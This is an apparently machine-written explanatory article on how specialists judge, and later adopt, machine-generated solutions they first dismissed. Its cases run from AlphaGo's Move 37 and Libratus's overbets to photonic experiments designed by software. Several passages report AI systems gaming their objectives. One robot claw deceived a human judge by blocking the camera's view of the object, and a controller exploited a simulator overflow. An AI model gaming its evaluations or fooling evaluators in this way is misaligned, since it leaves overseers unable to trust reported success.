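# How experts evaluate and come to adopt machine-generated solutions they first reject

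## What it means to reject and later adopt a machine's solution

Computer programs now propose moves in board games, layouts for scientific instruments, control schemes for machinery and proofs of open conjectures. Specialists sometimes call such a proposal a blunder, then adopt it a few years later. One example is the overbet in poker, a wager far larger than the pot. Top players long ignored it because they associated it with bad play. The program Libratus used it to beat leading professionals in 2017, and it has since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Noam Brown, who led the Libratus team, recounts this in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour.

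A machine-generated solution is a move, design, proof or plan that a program produces through search or learning, without a person choosing each step. Specialists initially reject it when they judge it wrong, impossible, pointless or unusable. They adopt it when they go beyond admitting that it works and use it, or the idea in it, in their own work.

Validation is any test that doesn't rely on the judgement of the system that produced the solution. This independence matters because wrong output rarely looks wrong. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), a mathematician's account of working with an AI system, describes fluent, plausible failures. In one, a rounding defect made a solver return nothing, which looked exactly like the result when no solution exists. The author checked each claim against an independently known quantity before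 building on it. Asking similar models for a second opinion is a weaker test. In a case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three further reviews by OpenAI's own ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. A dedicated checking system called OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

### How a program reaches a solution without precedent

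Someone first gives the program an objective, the score or goal it should maximise. The program generates candidates, scores them, keeps the better ones, varies those and repeats. An evolutionary algorithm varies candidates much as breeding does, by copying high-scoring ones with random changes and recombining them. In reinforcement learning, the program acts by trial and error and shifts towards whatever earned reward. Game programs often learn through self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. Physical designs are usually scored in a simulator, a computer model of the real system, because building thousands of poor designs is slow and expensive.

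Self-play requires no human examples. David Silver of DeepMind's AlphaGo team, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, describes it as millions of "micro discoveries" that build on each other until the program finds something people didn't know.

Training and experience lead specialists to rule out most options before consciously considering them. This usually helps, because most options are bad. But specialists rule out some options out of habit, following conventions that once worked and that nobody has rechecked, and others because they violate requirements that specialists take for granted and nobody wrote into the objective. A program that starts from random candidates has neither the habits nor the knowledge of these unstated requirements. Its solution may break a convention, which can be an advance, or violate an unstated requirement, which usually makes the solution useless. Both kinds of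 solution can score equally well, so specialists can't use the score to tell them apart.

"Without precedent" is also a matter of degree. The language models that now write proofs learned from an enormous body of human text. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), expert referees graded AI solutions to ten research problems. The systems tended to do best where a problem resembled results already in the literature, but they sometimes found arguments that differed from the human ones.

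### Four first objections

The bluntest way to reject a machine's solution is to assume that the operator or the program made an error. Go players suspected an operator's mistake when AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller case in which specialists tested this suspicion. Babak Hodjat was evolving sets of rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one selected input signal, and the system produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters assumed the scoring had a bug, but when they ran the solution on every possible case, it passed them all. The software evaluated rules in a fixed order, and the solution used that order to do part of the job.

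Other proposals look impossible. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they had an algorithm search, in a simulator, for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The team thought one combination, zero for all six feet, was impossible until they saw a video of the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. People who judge something impossible often reason correctly from an assumption they haven't noticed, in this case that walking means walking on feet.

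A specialist may also grant that a solution works and still find it pointless or ugly, as physicists did with a program's layouts for gravitational-wave detectors. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to find a light. The textbook design steers smoothly towards it, but many of the evolved robots got there by spinning in lopsided loops, which looks like a waste of motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, though, the spinners still worked at motor speeds where the textbook controller could not adjust quickly enough, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less. By the same analysis, the search kept finding spinners because they fill a huge part of the space of possible controllers, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. The complaint about ugliness had ignored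 speed and robustness, so answering it took a comparison on those measures as well as proof that the robot reaches the light.

The remaining objection is that the solution violates a requirement nobody stated. An evolutionary search for optical systems produced a design that was better by a factor of two than those earlier work had identified as probably optimal. The design met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Physicists similarly objected to a fusion-reactor controller whose use of coils strained the machine. In such cases the specialist knows of a constraint that the objective omits, so further testing against the same objective is useless. The practical response is to specify the missing constraint and run the search again.

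### Admitting that it works, understanding why, using it

Acceptance has three stages: specialists admit that the solution works, understand why it works, and use it. Many cases don't follow this order.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, is the clearest example of a result being accepted before it is understood. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had obtained with Anthropic's models. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several proof checkers, some in different programming languages, had accepted the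 result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years. Until then the proof is what philosophers and computer scientists call opaque, meaning that people cannot follow the reasons behind it. They can still use the theorem as a step in other proofs, so use can also come before understanding.

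The gap can also close quickly. In April 2026 Liam Price submitted a solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 1196 on a public list. The solution came from exchanges with GPT-5.4 Pro. Others worked out the approach and rewrote it readably. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts that by May eight mathematicians, including Price, had expanded the key idea into a cleaner proof.

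Sometimes experts come to understand a machine's solution before they accept it, and what they learn leads them to reject it. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Feldt could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The solutions were applying forces so large that the stored number overflowed and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing.

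Some people won't accept a solution until they understand it. *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026) studied 20 students, each with an AI answer that the researchers had found correct. None of the students accepted the answer as valid after a first reading, 12 of them because they couldn't follow the mathematics. One student objected that the AI's vector approach "is not the way we are solving it in class". Specialists can presumably follow more, but anyone might refuse a sufficiently opaque argument because they can't trace its steps.

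An expert can see that a machine's solution works and understand why, yet still choose not to use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version without talking. As Germany, normally a land power, Diplodocus built fleets and left its western border weak. Zijlstra explains that this succeeds because most French players did not see a naval Germany as a threat, so they didn't attack. He has taken up other ideas from the program, and suspects that experienced players could raise their average results by copying this opening. He still won't play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. The program was maximising its expected score, while Zijlstra also wants consistent results, so it would be odd to call his refusal a failure to learn.

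### First judgement against outcome

It is easy to confuse what specialists first thought of a machine-generated solution with whether the solution was sound. Here, "sound" means that the solution meets the specialists' real needs, including unstated constraints, so a design can score perfectly on its objective and still be unsound.

| First judgement | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The multiplexer with too few rules; the robot that walked on its elbows | The 20-metre lens |
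| Accepted | A new route to a result on random differential equations, which impressed the referees of *First Proof Second Batch* | A robot claw that only appeared to handle an object |

The claw example comes from an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, in which a person judged from video whether a system was manipulating an object. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had succeeded. Real cases are often less clear-cut than those in the table. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also covers eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each one that OpenAI's internal review had missed, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints had been accepted with these mistakes, but their main conclusions survived revision.

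Researchers who study human use of AI advice have names for the two kinds of misjudgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. How often each occurs depends on the judges, but also, very heavily, on how good the machine's proposals are to begin with. Let *s* be the share of proposals that are sound, *a* the chance that a judge rejects a sound one and *b* the chance that the judge rejects an unsound one. The share of rejections that are mistaken is then

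*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. In one condition, participants rejected 32.2% of the correct advice and 43.8% of the incorrect advice. With these figures, the formula gives about 69% of their rejections as mistaken. If the same people had the same error rates with a program that was right one time in twenty, fewer than 4% of their rejections would be mistaken. So a specialist who rejects strange output from an unproven program may be acting sensibly, even when that output later proves correct.

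Nearly all the famous cases come from one cell of the table: rejected, then shown to be sound. This is survivorship bias, a distortion that arises because people mainly remember the cases in which the machine proved right. Cases in the other cells are less likely to be retold. When specialists correctly reject a bad design, they fix the specification and carry on, which leaves little to tell. A good solution that everyone accepted at once makes a dull story, and an unsound solution that people accepted goes unnoticed until somebody catches the error. Even the famous cell is incomplete, because a sound proposal that specialists rejected and never tested leaves no trace. Survivorship bias therefore inflates the machine's record in one way and hides some of its successes in another, and nobody can tell from stories alone which effect is larger.

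Published collections are selective in a slightly different way. Lehman and colleagues chose surprising anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and many of these describe exploits and bugs. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning the outcome. Once somebody has explained the elbow-walking robot, the team's original doubt seems less reasonable than it was.

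Knowing how many problems an AI attempted helps in judging how often it succeeds. In *From Solvers to Research* (2026), AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures marked as open, and human experts evaluated what it found. They classed 13 as addressed, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with answers already in the literature. Anyone who heard only about the five would get a very different impression of the odds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) goes further by fixing 68 open problems in advance, with a budget of $300 each and formal verification of every solution, so that the failures count as well.

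### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports show that specialists can adopt a solution they first rejected, and when the people involved explain themselves, these reports are the best source on what changed their minds. They can't show how often this happens. Records of professional play can, because they include ordinary games as well as celebrated ones. They also show when a strategy began to spread, but reveal little about whether the players who copied it understood it. To find out what causes people to accept or refuse a solution, researchers need experiments that vary the advice or the explanation and keep everything else the same. These experiments usually rely on short tasks with known answers, and the participants may not be specialists. Theory addresses when a person ought to accept a solution, given how reliable the available checks are, but only the other evidence can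 show whether specialists behave that way.

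## Case reports from games: moves that looked like mistakes

Checking a single move is much harder than checking who won a game, because the result depends on everything both players did. A program can win despite a bad move or lose despite a good one. Players have checked moves in several ways, from replaying a position thousands of times to solving it completely, but in the most famous case they could do neither at the time.

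### AlphaGo's Move 37

In March 2016 in Seoul, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. About an hour into the second game, AlphaGo played a move that startled observers.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more empty points than the other. Territory is easiest to surround near the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary. Players count lines inwards from the edge. A stone on the third line is mostly meant to gain territory along the side, while one on the fourth line gives up some of that territory for influence over the centre.

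Lee had a single white stone on the fourth line, in a largely empty area on the right. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone diagonally next to it, one line further in, a move called a shoulder hit. A shoulder hit presses the other stone towards the edge, so that the attacker gets a wall facing the centre and the defender gets the territory underneath. The trade can be fair against a third-line stone, because that territory is only a thin strip, but the strip under a fourth-line stone is deeper, and players generally thought the attacker gave up too much. AlphaGo's stone was on the fifth line, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth.

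The rule had exceptions even then. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player recalled that the professional Takemiya had played similarly high moves when building a huge centre, and guessed that he would approve of Move 37. So the common claim that no human would have played it is probably a little too strong.

On the English-language broadcast, one commentator called the move very strange and the other said he had thought it was a mistake, according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). It was reasonable to suspect an operator's slip, since Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher, was placing AlphaGo's stones by hand. Marc Lanctot, who was watching in DeepMind's London office, recalls that the colleague narrating the game was taken aback and paused, and that the room then spent an hour or two trying to work out the plan behind the move. A poster in the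 forum thread repeated hearsay that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, laughed at the move along with others.

Accounts differ on what Lee did. In *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37*, he leaves the match room after the move and then takes nearly fifteen minutes to reply. In Gigaom's version, he was already outside smoking when AlphaGo played it. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts his thinking time at more than 12 minutes. Lee's own words are better evidence of what he thought of the move. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that he told reporters after the game that he was "speechless" and had never felt he was leading. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine calculating probabilities, and that this move changed his mind.

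Some players accepted the move quickly. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and had been practising against it since. He also found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board and began calling it beautiful. Kierulf (2016) gave a concrete reason for the move the same day in *AlphaGo Don't Care*. At move 15 AlphaGo had made a peep, a threat to cut two stones apart, which professionals usually save for much later. The shoulder hit made that early peep work, and Black ended up with about ten points of territory there.

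Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, was more reserved. He told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move had really surprised him and that he still didn't understand how AlphaGo had arrived at it, though he thought the game as a whole was exquisite. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that by September Fan, Gu Li and a third professional, Zhou Ruiyang, had finished a detailed analysis of all five games. Gu Li was rumoured to have laughed at the program six months earlier.

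#### What "1 in 10,000" meant

After the game, Silver looked up the program's calculations for the move. The program had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. Nearly every retelling repeats this figure. Google DeepMind's own page now gives it as the move's "chance of being used", which a reader could easily mistake for the odds of the move working.

The estimate came from a network that DeepMind had trained to imitate people, using about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. AlphaGo used it to decide which moves to examine first. A second network, trained on games that AlphaGo had played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position. While searching, AlphaGo repeatedly explored whichever move had the highest value of

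*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result of the continuations explored so far, *P* is the imitation network's probability, *N* is the number of times the search has passed through the position, *n* is the number of times it tried this move from there, and *c* is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves that people would play. For a move with a *P* of 1 in 10,000, that term is a thousand times smaller than for an equally explored move with a *P* of 1 in 10, so the search tries it late or never. But the term shrinks as *n* grows, so after enough tries the choice depends mostly on *Q*. This is consistent with Redmond's description of Move 37 as sitting on the edge of AlphaGo's search.

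On its own, the imitation network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs, so the low probability it gave a move was weak evidence that the move was bad. Google DeepMind also gives the same figure of 1 in 10,000 for a human move, Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win.

#### Whether the move won the game

In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis calls Move 37 decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. That doesn't fit well with what Redmond said the day after the game. He thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, and that AlphaGo pulled ahead after Lee played a few slack moves.

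Analysis by later programs supports Redmond's view. KataGo is strong enough that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo had a two-stone head start when he beat it 2–1 in 2026, as Lantz reports in *go lives*. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. So the move was good, but modern programs' estimate of who is ahead hardly changes around it. They also rate some alternatives to it about as highly, and they don't rate Lee's reply as a mistake.

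Without any search, a recent KataGo network gives Move 37 a probability of about 25%. This figure isn't directly comparable with AlphaGo's, because KataGo was trained on its own games and not to predict human moves. It does suggest that finding the move depends more on good judgement of the whole board than on deep calculation. Professionals in 2016 had very good judgement, but they had formed it on games in which players seldom made this trade.

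The commentators were wrong to suspect that Move 37 was a mistake, and many admirers have since been wrong about how much it mattered. Both groups erred because the only evidence available in March 2016 was AlphaGo's own estimate and the result of the game. If Lee had won, some of the same people might have gone on calling the move a blunder, even though it would have been just as good.

It is also hard to say what players adopted from the move. Silver says that it is now part of Go knowledge, but it suited one particular position, so players can't copy it as they would an opening. Zhou Ruiyang described a looser influence in comments published by Google DeepMind (2017), saying that players felt freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". Testing this claim would require records of what professionals went on to play. Lee has mixed feelings about where the move led. In *8 years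 later*, Lee (2024) wrote that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI. In an interview for Financial News' *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (2026), he said that he had learned Go as an art without right answers, and that players now in effect study from an answer sheet.

### Kasparov's suspicion of Deep Blue

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, made the opposite complaint, that a machine's moves were too good. He was playing a six-game match in New York against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. In the second game Deep Blue could have won pawns by advancing its queen. Chess programs of that period nearly always took material when they could, but Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then made a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with almost no way to fight back. Kasparov didn't believe a computer would play like this. He hinted that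 a strong human player had stepped in, and he asked to see the machine's logs.

IBM didn't hand over the logs immediately but later put them on the web. Logs can help to establish where a move came from, but players had to wait for better programs to judge whether it was good. These programs run on ordinary laptops and would easily beat Deep Blue. By their evaluations, Deep Blue's play in that game was not especially remarkable.

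Kasparov's respect for the machine also hurt him. He resigned the second game in a position that looked lost, and analysts soon found that he could have forced a draw. He seems to have assumed that Deep Blue wouldn't have allowed one. Something similar may have happened in the first game, when Deep Blue made a baffling rook move near the end. Kasparov's team looked for a deep reason and thought they had found one. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, later said that a bug had made the program pick a move at random, in which case the specialists' usual first suspicion, a malfunction, would have been correct.

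Kasparov did not change his mind in print until 2017, twenty years after the match. In his book *Deep Thinking*, he expresses more respect for the Deep Blue team than before, and a lower opinion of both his own play in the match and the machine's. Players didn't adopt anything in particular from the disputed moves. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, which ruled out a rematch, the most obvious further test.

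### TD-Gammon and the rollout

In the 1990s, backgammon players tested a disputed move directly. In backgammon, each player moves 15 checkers around a board according to dice. A checker standing alone can be hit, which means an opponent lands on it and it has to start again from the beginning. For years the standard way to play an opening roll of 4-1 was to bring a checker down with the 4 and use the 1 to place a lone checker on the player's own five-point, one of the most valuable spots on the board. This move, which players call slotting, risks a hit in return for a good chance of securing the point next turn.

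TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM, had learned mostly by playing against itself. It instead used the 1 to separate its two rearmost checkers, which players call splitting. To experts who had learned to slot, this seemed to give up a chance at the best point on the board for no obvious gain.

The program's results gave experts reason to take its opening moves seriously, but couldn't show whether those moves were right. After playing about 1.5 million games against itself, one version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Luck alone can easily shift the total by eight points or more over that many games, and the total reflects play in every kind of position, not just the opening.

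A rollout isolates the single decision. The analyst sets up the position after the first candidate play and has a program play both sides to the end, with random dice, thousands of times. Then the analyst does the same for the second candidate and compares the average results. A plain win counts for one point and a more complete win for two or three, and the result of one game varies with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points. After *n* games for each candidate, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about

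1.3 × √(2/*n*).

Good opening plays often differ by only a few hundredths of a point. Estimating the value of one play with a standard error of 0.01 points takes about 34,000 games. Backgammon players had long done rollouts by hand, but comparing two plays for a single opening roll this precisely would have taken them about 68,000 games, which was impractical. Analysts can reduce the number of games needed by correcting for lucky dice.

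A rollout played by TD-Gammon is only partly validation in the strict sense. The final scores are real results, so they don't depend on the program's evaluation of the opening position. But its evaluations still determine every later move, so if it handles one type of position badly, the rollout will undervalue plays that lead there. The remedy is to repeat the rollout with a different program. Stronger programs appeared within a few years, and their assessments of the 4-1 matched TD-Gammon's.

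By then most experts had already switched. In 1995, about three years after the program's first public games, Tesauro reported a near-universal conversion on this roll. The experts adopted a particular way to play particular rolls. Slotting, the older play, is still in use. For an opening 2-1, modern programs rate it almost equal to splitting, and good players use both.

### Two bishops against a knight

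A rollout always leaves some statistical error, but computers can solve chess endings with only a few pieces exactly. The best-known reversal of expert opinion concerns a king and two bishops against a king and knight, with no pawns. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive formation in which the knight sits near a corner with its king beside it. For more than a century, experts accepted that a defender who reached it could draw.

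Ken Thompson of Bell Labs solved the ending in 1983 by working backwards, a method called retrograde analysis:

1. The program lists every legal arrangement of the five pieces.
2. It marks as won every position where the defender is checkmated or has lost the knight for nothing.
3. It marks every position in which the attacker, to move, can reach a position already marked.
4. It marks every position in which the defender, to move, can only reach positions already marked.
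5. It repeats the last two steps until no new positions turn up. Whatever is still unmarked, the attacker can't force a win from.

The two bishops turned out to win against the knight from nearly every starting position. The 1851 formation only delays the loss, because the attacker can force the defender out of it, though the defender may set it up again in another corner. With best play on both sides, the attacker may need up to 66 moves to win the knight or give mate.

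Nobody had to trust Thompson's program, because anyone with enough computing power could repeat the calculation. Others did and got the same result, which left specialists little room to dispute the verdict. But the winning moves made no sense to people. The pieces seemed to wander for long stretches, and the database showed only the number of moves remaining, without reasons. In the 1990s, about ten years after chess players had the answer, the English grandmaster John Nunn finally broke the win into phases that a person could follow, while working through databases of this kind for his book *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*.

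The result also conflicted with the rules. A player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and this win can take 66. In 1989 the world chess federation, FIDE, extended the limit to 75 moves for this ending and a few others, but it dropped all such exceptions in 1992. Chess players fully accepted that the bishops win, but the rules allowed enough moves to do so for only three years. From the hardest starting positions, the defender can still claim a draw even though the bishops are winning in theory.

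### Libratus and the overbet

No computer can solve full-scale no-limit poker by working backwards. Even the two-player form has more possible situations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the players can't see each other's cards. Libratus used a kind of self-play, gradually shifting towards actions that would have worked better than the ones it had chosen.

Noam Brown, in the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, explains that with 100 dollars in the pot a person might bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or 150 if feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Strong players associated such overbets with bad play. They also had a sensible argument against them, which was that a huge bet wins only 100 dollars if the opponent folds, and an opponent who calls probably has a very good hand.

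The argument fails if the bettor mixes strong hands and bluffs in the right proportion. Suppose it is the last round of betting, the pot is *P* and the bet is *B*, and the bettor holds either a winning hand or a bluff. The opponent has to pay *B* for a chance at *P* + *B*, so calling breaks even when the share of bluffs is

*B* / (*P* + 2*B*).

When a player bets 100 into a pot of 100, up to one third of those bets can be bluffs without giving the opponent a profitable call. For Brown's bet of 10,000, the limit is just under one half. The opponent can't fold everything either, because bluffs would then make money automatically. For a pot *P* and a bet *B*, preventing this means calling with a share *P* / (*P* + *B*) of hands, which here is about 1%, so even an excellent hand may be borderline. Brown describes professionals with the second-best possible hand sitting for five minutes over one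 of these bets. A weak player who bets everything on a whim doesn't create this difficulty, because they bet with the wrong proportion of bluffs. The professionals had been right about the overbets they had seen, but had applied that judgement to all overbets.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game. The specialists lost by about 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand), and luck was very unlikely to explain that result over so many hands. At the end of each day, Brown's team gave them a log of every hand Libratus had held, whereas a player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. If the overbets had had an obvious weakness, four motivated experts with that log would have had a good chance of finding it.

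Still, the match tested the whole strategy, and nobody played a second one without the overbets. Brown credits the overbets in particular because he saw the experts struggle, but he built the program, so he isn't a neutral witness. The stronger evidence is that the professionals left saying they would overbet more. They accepted the idea within the three weeks of the match, faster than the backgammon players had. Professionals now routinely train with poker programs.

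### Diplodocus and a refusal to copy

Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert who won't play Diplodocus's naval opening for Germany in full, has borrowed from the rest of its play. In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe before the First World War. They capture supply centres, which allow them to keep more armies and fleets. Experienced players defend their home centres, the ones they start with, almost by reflex, partly because they can build new units nowhere else.

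Diplodocus, an AI that plays Diplomacy, often gave up its home territory. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, fought on elsewhere, later invaded its own country and finished in a very strong position. It took a similar gamble as Germany by building fleets, which do little to defend the country, so France could have attacked.

Zijlstra adopted a less extreme version of this idea. When he is under attack, he now prioritises areas that are easy to hold, mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, over his home centres. He also looks for early alliances that let him go for those areas from the start, such as one with France when he plays Germany. He says this was generally quite effective and kept him level with the program for a long time in one tournament. He would not stake the whole game on one ally before knowing who was friendly, which he says people get "trained out of" with experience.

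The program's record supports his suspicion that the full opening would raise his average. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. But unlike a bishop ending, which doesn't change when people learn about it, the opening's value depends on France continuing to see no threat in it. If strong players all took it up, France would presumably learn to attack, and the advantage could shrink or vanish.

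Zijlstra's story is also one player's recollection, and he was closer to this work than most experts because he helped develop Cicero, Meta's other Diplomacy program. His account explains his reasons better than statistics could, but it can't show whether other experts made the same choice, or whether his results improved because of the borrowed ideas or because he had spent so long playing a very strong opponent. A player who tried the naval Germany, lost badly three times and went back to armies would have been just as informative, but people rarely ask such players for their stories. Because Zijlstra won't play the full opening, his own games can't show whether he is right that it would help him.

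## Case reports from physics and engineering: designs that looked wrong

A Go program can play out positions in the game itself because the rules are complete, but a program that designs experiments or antennas relies on a simulator, which always leaves something out. Specialists who distrust such a design must check both whether the simulator calculated correctly and whether a real device would behave as predicted. They can check the first with a separate calculation, but the second usually requires building something, which could be as simple as a bent piece of wire or as large as an observatory.

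### Ten dimensions from two crystals

In late 2013 Mario Krenn, a student in Anton Zeilinger's group in Vienna, was trying to design an experiment with three entangled photons. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measuring one immediately fixes what a matching measurement on the others will show. Krenn and three colleagues worked on the problem at blackboards for weeks and failed. He then described the laboratory's components mathematically and wrote a program, later called MELVIN, that combined them at random and calculated the result. He left it running when he went home and found a proposed solution the next day, according to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*.

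Krenn improved the program so that it added any useful arrangement to its toolbox, and in March 2014 he gave it a harder task using two nonlinear crystals, which turn laser light into entangled pairs of photons. Each pair had three possible joint states, which Krenn compares to both photons being red, both green or both blue. With one pair from each crystal, there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so he assumed the entanglement could have at most nine dimensions. A week later, he found that the program had reported ten. He told Scientific American that he first thought the program had a bug "because the solution cannot exist" (*AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*).

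The multiplication was right, but it applied only when each crystal emits one pair. One crystal can also emit both pairs, giving four photons, while the other emits nothing. MELVIN had arranged the paths so that photons from one crystal seemed to have passed through both, which left no way to tell where they came from. The two possibilities, all four photons from the first crystal or all four from the second, then existed in superposition. The photons could therefore also be entangled in their source, which raised the total above nine.

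Zeilinger's group had demonstrated a simpler version of this effect in 1994. A pair of photons from one crystal travels through a second crystal, along exactly the paths that a pair from the second crystal would take. Suppose each crystal alone would produce *R* pairs per second. Since nothing reveals which crystal a pair came from, the quantum amplitudes of the two possibilities add before squaring, and the detectors register

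2*R*(1 + cos *φ*)

pairs per second, where *φ* is a phase that the experimenter controls by slightly changing the length of a path. With 1,000 pairs from each crystal, the total can be anything from 4,000 down to zero.

Krenn and Zeilinger discussed the ten-dimensional result for several days before they traced the trick to a 1991 experiment by Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel, which Krenn hadn't known about. Zeilinger had worked on the 1994 version, but MELVIN's layout was hard to recognise because it put the crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits light and recombines it, instead of at the start. The dates in the published accounts differ. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that the result dated from 2014, while Scientific American describes him puzzling over the printouts in a Viennese café in early 2016, so the doubt may have lasted longer than a few days.

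Once they had made the connection, the physicists no longer had to rely on MELVIN's simulator, because laboratories had already observed the underlying effect. They could also extend the idea by hand. They published it in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016). Krenn says none of the paper's co-authors invented its central idea. When the physicists counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four pair sources, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers for a problem in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. The physicists now represent photon paths as points and crystals as lines, and use these graphs to find new experiments, both by hand and with later programs.

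Experiments have since confirmed the principle. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (Kysela, Erhard and colleagues, 2019) describes a source, built on this principle, of photon pairs entangled in three dimensions. In 2021 a team led by Lan-Tian Feng put pair sources equivalent to four crystals on a single chip and collected data for more than 16 hours, during which a tabletop version would probably have drifted out of alignment. These experiments tested the idea and its extensions, but not the original ten-dimensional arrangement.

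Physicists disagree about how much credit the program deserves. Aephraim Steinberg of the University of Toronto thinks people might never have found this generalisation of the 1990s experiments. Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University is impressed but doesn't think such algorithms produce truly new ideas. Both views fit the facts, because MELVIN rediscovered a known technique in a setting where nobody had thought to use it.

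### Entanglement between photons with no shared past

This experience didn't make Krenn trust the next strange design. In 2021 his group was using a newer program, PyTheus, to work on entanglement swapping, a technique that Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed in the early 1990s. It starts with two entangled pairs of photons, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement on B and C destroys them and leaves A and D entangled, although those two have never interacted.

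PyTheus starts from a graph that contains every possible experiment of a given size. It measures the difference between the state the graph produces and the state the physicists want, then adjusts the graph until the difference disappears. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for the best way to do entanglement swapping and got a layout that looked nothing like the standard one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* quotes Krenn as saying he "was convinced that it must be wrong."

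The new layout was simpler than Zeilinger's and used ideas from multiphoton interference, a separate area of research. It again relied on uncertainty about which sources had emitted the photons. In an example with four sources, each can emit one of the pairs AB, CD, AC and BD, so none emits A and D together. The experimenter keeps only the runs in which exactly one photon arrives on each path, which happens when the sources emit either AB and CD or AC and BD. A and D are both in state 0 in the first case and both in state 1 in the second, while B and C look the same in either. Because nothing reveals which sources fired, A and D end up in a superposition of 00 and 11, which is an entangled state. The design needs neither entangled pairs at the start nor the usual joint measurement.

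Krenn's team dealt with the suspicion of a software error by checking the design with a separate mathematical analysis, which confirmed that it would entangle photons with no shared past. The physics of a few photons is so well established that a correct analysis was already strong evidence. But real sources and detectors are imperfect, and an effect that depends on hiding where photons came from can disappear if the equipment reveals their origin. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that it worked. The test was independent of PyTheus, though not fully independent of Krenn, who was a co-author.

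### Gravitational-wave detectors

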